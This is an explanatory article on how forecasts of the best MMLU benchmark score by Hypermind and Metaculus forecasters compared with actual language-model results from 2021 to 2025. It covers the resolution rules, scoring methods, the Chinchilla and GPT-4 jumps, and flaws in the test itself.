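# Forecasts of the best MMLU score on Metaculus and Hypermind, and how AI progress outran them

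## The MMLU test and the questions asked about it

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a multiple-choice exam for language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It covers 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law, and became one of the best-known measures of AI progress. Two forecasting platforms asked people to predict the best score achieved by 30 June of a given year, up to 2025. Hypermind, which pays selected forecasters for accuracy, ran the first contest in 2021 for the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley machine learning professor who co-wrote the test. Metaculus, a public site that merges its users' forecasts into a single "community prediction", followed in July 2022. The best scores were far above the Hypermind forecasts, and in 2023 the best score was a few points above the Metaculus community prediction.

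### What the test measures

Models passed human level on GLUE, an earlier set of language tasks from 2018, within a year, and took about as long to match people on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) looked for material that people have to study to learn. Students collected 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice papers for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. Each subject has at least 100 test questions. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%.

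In one of the easier questions, from high school mathematics, the test-taker must say how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76 because the list includes both ends; just subtracting 25 from 100 gives 75. In a professional medicine question, by contrast, the test-taker must work out from a patient's blood results which vessel the surgeons damaged during a thyroid operation.

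Researchers give the model a line naming the subject, then up to five solved questions from that subject, then the new question. The model assigns each of the letters A, B, C and D a probability of coming next, and the most likely letter counts as its answer. Researchers call this "few-shot" testing when the prompt contains solved examples and "zero-shot" when it contains none. In either case, they do not train the model on the task first.

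In 2020 the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 43.9% when given a few example questions and answers in its prompt. The three smaller versions, of up to 13 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. The largest version's scores varied widely by subject, with 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model that its developers had tuned on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9%.

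The human scores usually quoted with these numbers are less reliable than they look. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 34.5%. The expert score of roughly 89.8% is an estimate, since no panel of experts took the test. Hendrycks and colleagues used the score of a candidate at the 95th percentile wherever they could get real exam results (about 87% for medical licensing) and made what they call an educated guess for the rest. Most later discussion uses this figure, usually rounded to 90%, as the "expert level". Some of the test's questions contain errors, so the top of the scale is uncertain too.

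A forecaster who read the paper in 2021 could have found reasons to expect either fast or slow progress. GLUE and SuperGLUE had each stayed difficult for models for about a year, and increasing GPT-3's size alone had raised its score from chance level to 43.9%. But Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would solve the test. By the scaling estimates of the time, a model ten times larger needed about five times as much data, and people have written far less about esoteric subjects than about everyday life. Specialized training had also brought limited gains in professional law. A small model tuned on about 2,000 extra law questions scored 32.8%, and further training on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases raised its score only to 36.1%.

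Forecasters on both platforms also predicted scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems with free-form answers. According to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%, and the best model scored about 7% when the dataset came out in January 2021.

### What counted as the record

Metaculus took over Hypermind's rule and quoted it in full, as Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* shows ("SOTA" is short for state of the art, the highest eligible score to date). It has five parts:

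- The outcome is the highest MMLU score that any eligible model has achieved by 30 June of the year in question.
- A model is ineligible if its developers trained it specifically on MMLU data.
- The developers need not release the model to the public.
- They must report the score in a paper (a preprint is enough) or through an official channel of an industry laboratory, such as a research blog or a press release.
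- In doubtful cases the organisers defer to a leaderboard.

The ban on training still allows few-shot prompts. The five solved questions come from a small part of MMLU set aside for this purpose, and the model processes them without any change to its parameters. Accidental exposure is harder to police, because a model trained on much of the internet may have seen some of the questions there. Hendrycks and colleagues checked GPT-3 for this. If it had memorised questions, it should have found their wording highly predictable and also answered them well. Instead, predictability and accuracy were negatively correlated across subjects in the few-shot setting (−0.56). They also noted that most of their sources print questions and answers on separate pages. This is decent evidence that GPT-3 had not memorised the questions, but it doesn't cover later models trained on more text.

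The leaderboard was presumably the one that Hendrycks and colleagues kept in the test's code repository, where developers could ask for an entry. It would not have settled every case, because it listed a fine-tuned GPT-3 (one given extra training on selected examples) at 53.9% alongside few-shot models. In their 2020 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues had fine-tuned several smaller models partly on MMLU's own spare questions, and a score obtained that way would have broken the rule. UnifiedQA's 48.9% followed the rule, so on a strict reading it was the record that forecasters started from. Planned Obsolescence instead starts from few-shot GPT-3's 43.9%.

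Even carefully worded questions left room for dispute over whether a model could use tools such as a calculator. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) summed up the outcome as the "highest credibly claimed" accuracy. A reader then brought up a new result of 84.3% on MATH from GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to GPT-3, working with a code interpreter. The result came too late for the 2023 date, but the reader saw nothing in the Metaculus text that would exclude one like it. Another commenter, who had helped collect the human scores on MATH, replied that results obtained with a calculator were never meant to count on that test. That condition appeared in a comment under a different Metaculus question. The same commenter thought a calculator would be fine on MMLU, since many of the underlying exams allow one.

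The organisers also largely accepted the scores that laboratories reported, and laboratories do not all give the test in the same way. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, complained that developers often produce their MMLU scores by inconsistent or problematic methods, and set up a leaderboard with standard prompts. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports that different software versions of the test can give widely different scores and even change the order of the models. Hendrycks and colleagues had already noticed that UnifiedQA lost several percentage points when they dropped a single end-of-text marker from its input. None of this could explain away a forecasting error of ten points, but the choice of prompt might account for much of an error of two or three points.

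The best published MMLU score never falls, and it rises in jumps when a stronger model is published. Excluding the fine-tuned GPT-3, it stayed at 48.9% for about fourteen months. It rose to 60.0% in December 2021, when DeepMind published its model Gopher, and to 67.5% less than four months later with DeepMind's Chinchilla. Forecasters therefore had to predict both how good the next models would be and whether their developers would publish before the deadline.

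The second guess could matter a great deal. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, notes that the 50.3% result that settled the 2022 MATH question came out on the day of the deadline. He had heard that this was a coincidence. If the result had come out a day later, the record would have stayed near 7%, and the same forecasts would have looked too high instead of far too low.

The forecasts were also about published scores, which can lag well behind what laboratories have already achieved. One participant in the Hypermind contest commented on Steinhardt's 2023 review that they had stayed out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

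### When the questions opened

Hypermind's contest was open from August to the end of September 2021. Besides MMLU and MATH, it covered a video recognition test and a test of how well image classifiers withstand deliberately misleading pictures. Each of the four benchmarks had a $5,000 prize pool, which the organisers split across the four yearly dates, with larger payouts for later dates. Hypermind later accepted new forecasts for 2023 until 14 August 2022.

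Metaculus opened its version on 4 July 2022, according to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022). It opened a companion question on MATH the same day.

| Platform | What forecasters predicted | Opened | Closed | Dates covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | When AI will reach "competency" on MMLU | 28 September 2020 | Due to close 31 December 2040 | None: the answer is itself a date |
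| Hypermind | Best MMLU score | August 2021 | End of September 2021; for 2023, also 14 August 2022 | 30 June 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 |
| Metaculus | Best MMLU score | 4 July 2022 | 29 June 2025 | 30 June 2023, 2024 and 2025 |

The order of events matters when comparing the platforms. Chinchilla came out at the end of March 2022, after the first Hypermind forecasts and before the Metaculus question existed. Its score of 67.5% decided Hypermind's 2022 question and was the starting point for Metaculus users. The Metaculus question's text included this score and a warning that it was well outside the earlier forecasters' intervals, which was the reason for asking again.

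Metaculus seems never to have collected a forecast of the MMLU score for 2022 that could be compared with Hypermind's. Its older question, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* (2020), had been open since the month the test appeared, but users answered it with a date rather than a score (at one point the median of 86 forecasters was August 2025). Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, reviewed 111 Metaculus questions on AI progress. Of these, 69 had a clear result by June 2023, when any question with a 2022 deadline should have been resolved. Several of the 69 gave 2022 dates for other benchmarks, such as the image recognition test ImageNet, but none was about MMLU.

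### Judging a forecast

Forecasters on both platforms gave probability distributions, spreading 100% of probability over the possible scores, and there is more than one way to mark such an answer. An invented case shows the differences. Ann and Ben each forecast the best score on some exam at a future date, and each spreads the probability evenly within ten-point bands:

| | 40 to 50 | 50 to 60 | 60 to 70 | 70 to 80 |
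|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2% | 48% | 48% | 2% |
| Ben | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |

The result is 72. Both forecasts have a median of 60, with half the probability on either side, so each median is 12 points too low and the forecasts tie on that measure.

A 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of a forecast. Ann's interval, from 50.6 to 69.4, misses the result, while Ben's, from 42.5 to 77.5, contains it. The percentile of the outcome gives more detail. It is the share of probability that the forecaster placed below the actual result, which was 98.4% for Ann and 84% for Ben. A percentile near 50 means that the result fell in the middle of the forecast, and one near 100 means that the forecaster badly underestimated it. The outcome was at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast for MMLU in 2023.

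Coverage alone would reward vagueness, because an interval from 0 to 100 never misses. Platforms therefore pay or rank people by a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is "proper" if forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. The logarithmic score is the standard example, and *Scoring Rules and Automated Market Makers*, a wiki page on the subject, describes all Metaculus scores as variants of it. With f as the forecast's probability density and x as the result, and with the sign set so that higher is better, it is

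score = ln f(x).

Ann put 2% on the band from 70 to 80, or 0.002 per point, so she scores ln 0.002 = −6.2. Ben put 0.02 per point there and scores −3.9. If the result had been 61, Ann's confidence would have earned her the better score, −3.0 against Ben's −3.5.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose Ben believes the probabilities in the table but is tempted to copy Ann's sharper forecast. He gives a 40% chance that the result lands in one of the outer bands, so copying Ann has an expected score of 0.4 × (−6.2) + 0.6 × (−3.0), or about −4.3, compared with about −3.7 for his own forecast. The penalty for being nearly certain and wrong has no limit. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* notes that a forecaster who gave 0% to the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question scores minus infinity. Metaculus also averages a user's points over the life of a question, which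 favours people who forecast early.

A single result is weak evidence about whether someone's intervals are the right width, since a well-calibrated 90% interval should miss one time in ten. The yearly MMLU dates are also not independent trials. A record set in 2022 still stands in 2023, so for anyone who forecast all four years in 2021 and never revised, one early jump also counted against their forecasts for every later year.

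## The 2021 Hypermind forecasts and the 2022 result

In 2021, forecasters in the first year of the Hypermind contest predicted that the best MMLU score on 30 June 2022 would be 57.1%. The record on that date was 67.5%, outside the 90% credible interval of their combined forecast.

Open Philanthropy paid for the contest. Steinhardt put the number of participants at 60 to 70, while *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives 73 for the MMLU forecast. Besides the four benchmarks, the contest included two questions about how much computing power different countries and organisations would use.

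### How the forecasts looked in 2021

Steinhardt wrote in August 2021 that the projected progress on mathematics and specialised knowledge was faster than he would have expected, and that he now expected more progress in AI over the next four years. The MATH forecasts surprised him most. Forecasters expected the score to rise from 6.9% at the time to 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, a trend he called "wild".

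Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record on other platforms, also entered the contest and published his predictions. He expected slower progress than the crowd on both MATH and MMLU. These are only two people, but neither thought the 57.1% forecast was too low.

The size of the forecast improvement depends on where it started, and sources disagree about that. The leaderboard that Steinhardt (2022) reproduces in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* offers three candidates:

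| Starting score | Model | Forecast gain (points) | Actual gain (points) | Actual gain as a multiple of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43.9% | GPT-3, few-shot | 13.2 | 23.6 | 1.8 |
| 48.9% | UnifiedQA | 8.2 | 18.6 | 2.3 |
| 53.9% | GPT-3, fine-tuned | 3.2 | 13.6 | 4.3 |

The forecasters probably saw UnifiedQA's score of 48.9%. One participant later recalled that Hypermind plotted the current score for them. Lifland, writing while the contest was open, gave the record as 49.8%, but no model on the leaderboard has that score, so he most likely swapped the last two digits of 48.9%.

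On that reading, the forecasters expected a gain of 8.2 points in a little under a year, and the actual gain was more than twice as large. Their forecast was not especially cautious given what they knew, because the record had not moved since October 2020 and they were already predicting that progress would speed up.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

The forecast lasted about four months. Gopher's 60.0% in December 2021 was already 2.9 points above the prediction for the following June.

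Gopher was bigger than GPT-3 but trained in mostly the same way. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with 280 billion parameters, 60% more than GPT-3, trained on the same amount of text, 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The training data also changed. The researchers built a new collection of web pages, books, news and code, and removed repetitive, duplicated and low-quality text. Each stage of cleaning improved the results of their test models.

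Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's, but DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. The two models needed about the same amount of computation. A common approximation puts the number of arithmetic operations in training at six times the parameters times the tokens:

- Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10²³
- Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³

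To see why the smaller model did better, it helps to look at the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the results of more than 400 training runs. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on too little text. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the runs. With a fixed computing budget, N times D is roughly fixed too, so a developer who doubles the parameters must halve the text. Gopher's penalty for too few parameters was already small and its penalty for too little text was large, so DeepMind could cut the parameters by three quarters and gain more from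 the extra text than it lost from the smaller size.

Developers had been building oversized models partly because of an influential 2020 analysis by Kaplan and colleagues. They recommended that a developer with ten times the computing power make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 3.2 times each.

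The comparison is limited because Hoffmann and colleagues had only two training runs at this scale and also made small changes to Chinchilla's training algorithm and to the way it splits text into tokens. But the MMLU gain was broad. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects, tied in two and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. The paper's table of MMLU results also lists the Hypermind forecasts, and Chinchilla beat even the one for June 2023 (63.4%) fifteen months early.

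Gopher accounts for 2.9 points of the forecasters' 10.4-point error, and if progress had stopped there, the forecast would have looked quite good. Chinchilla added the other 7.5 points with about the same amount of computation. Someone who extrapolated from a correct guess of how much computation DeepMind would use could still have missed most of this gain.

### Whether PaLM should have set the record

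In April 2022, between Chinchilla's release and the deadline, Google published PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. PaLM is missing from the leaderboard in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, and Steinhardt settled the question with Chinchilla's 67.5%. PaLM did not need to be on the leaderboard to qualify, because a score in a paper was enough.

There is some reason to think PaLM was ahead of Chinchilla, because it scored 58.7% on MMLU's 19 science, technology, engineering and mathematics subjects, compared with Chinchilla's 54.9%. Those subjects are a third of the test, so the lead amounts to about 1.3 points overall. To match PaLM, Chinchilla would have needed to score at least 1.9 points higher on average across the other 38 subjects, which is possible because the two models had different strengths. Either way, counting PaLM could only have raised the record and increased the forecasters'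 error.

### The other three benchmarks

MMLU was not the contest's worst miss:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference (points) | Within the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| Resistance to misleading images (adversarial CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

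If all four 90% intervals had been the right width and the results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. The results weren't independent, because the same advances in language models helped on both MATH and MMLU, so the two misses are weaker evidence against the forecasts than the 5% suggests.

The MATH result came from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical and technical text. Minerva produced many solutions to each problem, and its most common answer was the one scored. According to *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, this voting method added almost 17 points. Without it, Minerva would have scored about 33%, and the forecasters would still have been badly wrong, because Planned Obsolescence reports that they thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely. With voting, Minerva came within two points of their forecast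 for 2025.

In the table, three measures of capability had beaten the forecasts, while the one measure of robustness had fallen short. This worried Steinhardt because it suggested to him that safety was progressing more slowly than capability. The evidence about safety is thin, since it comes from one image recognition benchmark whose result was 3.8 points below the forecast and inside the interval.

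### Whether the forecasters or the platform were at fault

The results may reflect a badly run contest more than anything about AI. Steinhardt considered this in his 2022 review and listed three possible faults: the prizes were small, Hypermind's interface restricted what people could enter, and the participants may not have been good enough.

The prize money was modest. Each benchmark's $5,000 pool came to about $80 per participant, or an average of $20 for each of the four yearly dates. The earlier dates had smaller prizes. Lifland reported that the whole contest offered only $3,000 for 2022, rising to $12,000 for 2025. If the organisers split the $3,000 evenly over the six questions, a typical participant could expect around $8 for forecasting MMLU in 2022, too little for most people to do much research.

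The participants' skill is harder to judge. Planned Obsolescence calls them superforecasters, meaning generalists with strong records on earlier questions, but this may be too generous, since Lifland believed that anyone could enter. But his own result gives little reason to think that better generalists would have predicted the jump. He led the overall leaderboard on INFER, another forecasting platform, and ranked ninth on Metaculus, yet he finished 70th of 146 in Hypermind's 2022 rankings after missing badly on both MATH and MMLU.

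Steinhardt replied to these objections with two other forecasts, both about MATH. One was Lifland's. Steinhardt noted that Lifland had not complained about the interface on that question, and that the result of 50.3% was even further into the tail of Lifland's forecast than of the crowd's. Lifland answered that Steinhardt had posted the graph for a different question, but he agreed that the right one made his forecast look no better. He had not used the full width that Hypermind allowed for MATH. With a more flexible interface he would probably have given high scores more weight, but he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

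For the other forecast, Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. Its members used a different tool that let them draw any distribution. They gave about a 75% chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be below 50.3%, the score Minerva reached in 2022. Presumably they would have thought a score that high far less likely for 2022.

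This is good evidence that low pay and a clumsy interface did not cause the MATH error, although the two forecasts may not be fully independent, since Lifland is a member of Samotsvety. It is much weaker evidence about the MMLU error. Almost no reasonable change to the contest would have eliminated an error as large as the one on MATH, but some might have eliminated the 10.4-point error on MMLU. Steinhardt also argued that the forecasters can't have lacked some obvious expertise, because they had done better than he had and probably better than the typical machine learning researcher. But he had registered no forecasts of his own in 2021, so this comparison rests on his stated surprise and his impression of his colleagues. He later conceded in a comment that the forecasters seemed not to be very good at AI questions, or had not tried hard enough.

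The most serious problem with the MMLU forecasts is Hypermind's interface, which capped the standard deviation of each forecast and so limited how widely people could spread their probability. The cap varied from question to question. In 2021, before anyone knew the results, Lifland wrote that the limits seemed arbitrary and made both his forecasts and the crowd's much narrower than they should have been. He also asked in his notes on MMLU why the maximum was so low. After the result, he estimated a 40% chance that a higher cap would have brought 67.5% inside his own 90% interval, and thought the same might be true of the crowd's.

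Some forecasters may have wanted wider intervals than Hypermind would accept, so the MMLU miss doesn't prove that they were overconfident. But the cap on interval width didn't stop anyone from moving their whole forecast upwards. Lifland had told readers to focus mainly on his medians because the interface distorted the rest, and his median for MMLU was lower than the crowd's.

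## The Metaculus forecasts for 2023, 2024 and 2025

In July 2022, after Hypermind's first miss, Metaculus users predicted much faster progress, and the best scores turned out only a little above their medians:

| Date | Metaculus median in July 2022 | Best score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2023 | About 83% | 86.4% | +3.4 |
| 30 June 2024 | 88% | 88.7% to 91.7%, depending on the prompts allowed | +0.7 to +3.7 |
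| 30 June 2025 | 93% | Probably 93.3% | +0.3 |

Only the 2023 score is an official result. Metaculus seems never to have published one for 2024 or 2025, so the scores for those years are the ones laboratories reported.

### How Steinhardt built his forecast

Steinhardt made his own forecast for June 2023 at about the same time and explained his reasoning in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. His forecast was close to the Metaculus one, so his reasoning gives some idea of how a well-informed person could reach such a number in mid-2022. He and his research group spent about an hour in total on the MATH and MMLU forecasts.

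He began with a model that nobody had built. On MMLU's 19 science and mathematics subjects, Minerva scored 75.0% with majority voting, compared with Chinchilla's 54.9%. A model as good as Minerva on those subjects and as good as Chinchilla on the rest would score

67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%.

More than half of this 6.7-point gain depends on voting. Without it, Minerva scored 63.9% on the science subjects, and the same calculation gives only 70.5%. Steinhardt thought there was about a 65% chance that someone would combine the two models' strengths within the year. There was doubt because the models belonged to different laboratories, and at least one laboratory would have to train a new model.

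He then added 5 points for other improvements that looked easy, bringing the total to 79.2%. About 3 of those points were for further progress in science and mathematics. The rest were for things like better chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. He also considered retrieval, which lets a model look up facts in a collection of documents, but gave it only a 20% chance of making a difference in time.

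As a check, he extrapolated the trend. The best few-shot score had risen from 43.9% in July 2020 to 67.5% in March 2022, or about 1.2 points a month. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed down after a burst of early gains. Steinhardt thought MMLU was already past that burst, so he assumed only a mild slowdown, to 75% of the earlier pace:

1.2 × 12 × 0.75 = 10.8 points.

Adding this to 74.2% gives 85%. That starting point is high for a trend in published records, because nobody had published a score of 74.2%. Starting from the actual record of 67.5% gives 78.3%. In Steinhardt's defence, Minerva did exist, and Chinchilla's record was already more than three months old. With hindsight, he would have done best to assume no slowdown. A straight line of 1.2 points a month from Chinchilla's release reaches 85.5% at the end of June 2023, less than a point below the actual result.

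Given the two estimates, 79.2% and 85%, he leaned towards a median of 83%. He then lowered this to allow for the possibility that no new leading language model would appear. He counted six since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or about 18%. Without a new model, he expected the record to stay between 67.5% and 74.2%. The 18% was probably too high, since three of the six models had appeared in the five months from December 2021 to April 2022.

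His final forecast was:

| Percentile | Best MMLU score by 30 June 2023 |
|---|---|
| 18th | 74% |
| 25th | 77% |
| 50th (median) | 82% |
| 75th | 89% |

### Metaculus and Hypermind compared

Steinhardt looked at the Metaculus forecast only after making his own. For MMLU, he found the two similar and kept his forecast. For MATH, he raised his median from 71% to 73% because the Metaculus median was 74%. He didn't write down the Metaculus median for MMLU. The 83% figure comes from a comment a reader left under his post after GPT-4's release, and it fits his later description of the Metaculus forecast as slightly more optimistic than his.

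Hypermind's forecasters were much more cautious:

| Forecast | Median for June 2023 | Expected gain over 67.5% (points) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 72.5% | 5.0 | −13.9 |
| Steinhardt | 82% | 14.5 | −4.4 |
| Metaculus | About 83% | 15.5 | −3.4 |

They had raised their median from 63.4% the year before, but they expected a gain of only 5 points when the record had just risen by 18.6 in a year. Their median was below the 74.2% that Steinhardt got by combining two existing models, and he wrote at the time that it seemed too low. Hypermind's forecasters had four more weeks to respond before their question closed, but when Steinhardt reviewed the forecasts in 2023, the result was still far outside their distribution.

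This is harder to excuse than the 2021 miss, because by August 2022 the forecasters had seen two sudden jumps on this test.

Hypermind did do better on MATH. Its median for 2023 was 64.1%, and the result of 69.6% was within its range.

### Flan-PaLM and GPT-4

Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further to follow instructions, set the next record in October 2022. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 lists Flan-PaLM's score as 75.2%. That was already 2.7 points above Hypermind's median forecast, more than eight months before the date the forecast was for.

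Flan-PaLM still scored well below what Metaculus users and Steinhardt expected, at roughly the 21st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. It did not determine the result of any yearly question, because it came out after the 2022 deadline and GPT-4 surpassed its score before the next one.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and reported an MMLU score of 86.4%, 11.2 points above Flan-PaLM. Steinhardt had given about a one-in-three chance to a score at least that high, so the result was only a little above his expectations. On MATH, the result was slightly below his median of 73%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast. Both results are consistent with good calibration, but two are too few to establish it.

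When the 2023 question closed, the Metaculus median was 86.61%, only 0.2 points from the result. This is almost no evidence of foresight, because GPT-4 had been public for more than three months and forecasters only had to guess whether another model would beat it by the end of June. They still put more than a quarter of their probability on scores below 85.6%, which were no longer possible unless someone overturned GPT-4's score.

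 Metaculus asks for smooth curves, which probably explains this, since a smooth curve can't put all its weight on one score.

Forecasts from the months before GPT-4's release are also hard to interpret, because some people already knew its score. The forecasts from July 2022 are a better test of foresight. The participant who stayed out of Hypermind's MMLU question because they knew the score also entered the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, and skipped the question there too. Others who knew the score may have forecast anyway. Readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether that would be wrong. One thought prediction markets should welcome inside information because it makes forecasts more accurate. Another replied that OpenAI's staff and early testers had a duty to keep its secrets, which included not betting on them.

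### Which improvements Steinhardt predicted

A forecast can be close for the wrong reasons, so in 2023 Steinhardt also checked his reasoning against what OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-4:

| Source of improvement | What he expected in 2022 | What happened with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| General improvements to language models, including scale | Most of the gain | The main source of the gain |
| Combining the strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva | 65% likely, worth 6.7 points | A good balance of size and training text, but OpenAI did not disclose how much mathematics the text contained |
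| Further work on science and mathematics | About 3 points | No clear evidence |
| Better chain-of-thought prompting | A small gain | Not part of the 86.4% result |
| Retrieval | 20% likely | Not part of the 86.4% result |

He rated his reasoning as fairly good. He was right on the main point, that the gains would come from better language models in general, not from work aimed at MMLU. But his itemised estimate had no entry for scale, and most of its points were for science and mathematics. At 79.2%, it was 7.2 points too low. The trend estimate of 85% was only 1.4 points too low, and he could make it without predicting where the gains would come from. His final forecast was good largely because he gave the trend so much weight.

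Steinhardt also noticed that several known prompting methods would probably have raised GPT-4's score, but nobody had formally documented their effect on MMLU. If someone had done so before the deadline, the record would have been higher and the Metaculus forecast would have looked worse.

### The results for 2024 and 2025

In July 2022 the median Metaculus forecasts were 88% for 2024 and 93% for 2025. The 2025 forecast struck Steinhardt because it meant that a single model would match specialists on written exams across many fields. Metaculus users became more optimistic after GPT-4's release, and by August 2023 their median forecast for 2024 had risen to 90.2%.

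In November 2025, months after the last deadline, Metaculus still listed the question as awaiting resolution. The scores reported by the laboratories themselves give a fairly good idea of the answer, although they depend heavily on the choice of prompts.

In December 2023, *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023) reported that Google's largest model, Gemini Ultra, was the first to reach human-expert performance on MMLU. It scored 90.04%, just above the estimated expert level of 89.8%. For each question, Google had the model write many chains of reasoning and used their most common answer if enough of them agreed. Otherwise, the model answered directly. Mai and Liang point out that with ordinary five-shot prompts Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% scored by GPT-4, which was nine months older. Whether Gemini Ultra held the record therefore depended on the prompting method.

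Two more models came out before the June 2024 deadline. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 85.9% with ordinary prompts and 91.7% with majority voting, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 1.5 Pro is now the most capable LLM on the market*. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June (Goldman 2024, *Anthropic’s rivalry with OpenAI heats up*). It scored 88.7% with ordinary prompts and 90.4% with chain-of-thought prompts, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*.

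| Method | Leading score by 30 June 2024 | Compared with the July 2022 median (88%) | Compared with the August 2023 median (90.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, direct answer | 88.7% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | +0.7 | −1.5 |
| Five examples, written reasoning | 90.4% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | +2.4 | +0.2 |
| Majority vote over many answers | 91.7% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | +3.7 | +1.5 |

The 91.7% score is the strongest candidate for the record, because the rules did not restrict prompts and Steinhardt had accepted majority voting for the 2022 MATH result. The best score was higher than the July 2022 forecast under all three methods. Participants in the XPT had also expected a lower score, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Whether the best score was higher than the August 2023 forecast depends on the method.

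Differences this small may not mean much. In June 2024 Anthropic quoted OpenAI's figure for GPT-4o as 88.7%, while a later OpenAI table lists the May 2024 version at 87.2%. Mai and Liang mention a larger gap, between the 71.8% Google had reported and the 65.22% outside researchers measured with five-shot prompts.

OpenAI had the leading scores for 2025. Metaculus' *On January 1, 2025, which frontier AI lab* (2024) resolved to OpenAI as the lab with the highest MMLU score for a publicly available model. A table in *simple-evals*, OpenAI's collection of testing software, gives 91.8% for o1 and 93.3% for o3 at its highest reasoning setting. The rows have no dates, but OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and stopped updating the table in July, so the o3 score probably appeared before the deadline. That would put the record 0.3 points above the forecasters' median from three years earlier. Without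 o3, the record would have been about a point below the median.

One reader of Steinhardt's forecast had found 93% plausible for a different reason. After GPT-4's release, this reader plotted models' error rates against their training computation and estimated that reaching 93.1% would take about 41 times as much as GPT-4 had used. The estimate relied on a rumour about GPT-4's size. It also covered only training, whereas o1 and o3 gain much of their ability from reasoning at length before they answer. GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model without that kind of reasoning, scored 90.8%.

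### Errors in the test

By 2025 the scores also had little room left to rise, because some MMLU questions are flawed. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, for unclear questions, unclear options, no correct option, several correct options and wrong answer keys. They found errors in more than 9% of the sample. The sample gave small subjects as much weight as large ones, and the estimate for the whole test is 6.49%.

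The errors are unevenly spread. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had an error, and about a third had the wrong answer marked as correct. In one formal logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked wrong, although the two formulas mean the same thing. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that the test-taker is not shown.

A model that answered every sound question correctly and every flawed one incorrectly would score 93.5%. It could score higher by guessing. Random guesses would get a quarter of the flawed questions right, raising the score to about 95.1%, and a model could do better still where a question is merely unclear and the intended answer is easy to guess. A knowledgeable model is certain to lose the mark only when the answer key is wrong, and not even then if it has memorised the key. Gema and colleagues found possible signs of memorisation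 in professional law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones.

A realistic limit on the score is therefore in the mid-90s, only a few points above the 2025 median. The best score could exceed the 2023 forecast by more than ten points, but it had almost no room to exceed the 2025 one. The 2025 forecast was accurate partly because of this limit, since even much faster progress than Metaculus users expected would have produced a similar score.

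### The question about "competency"

The older Metaculus question asked when AI would reach "competency" on MMLU. In one version of the forecast, the median was 28 July 2025, and the middle half ran from November 2024 to September 2026. In March 2025, Metaculus showed a median of 6 August 2025 beside its question about yearly scores.

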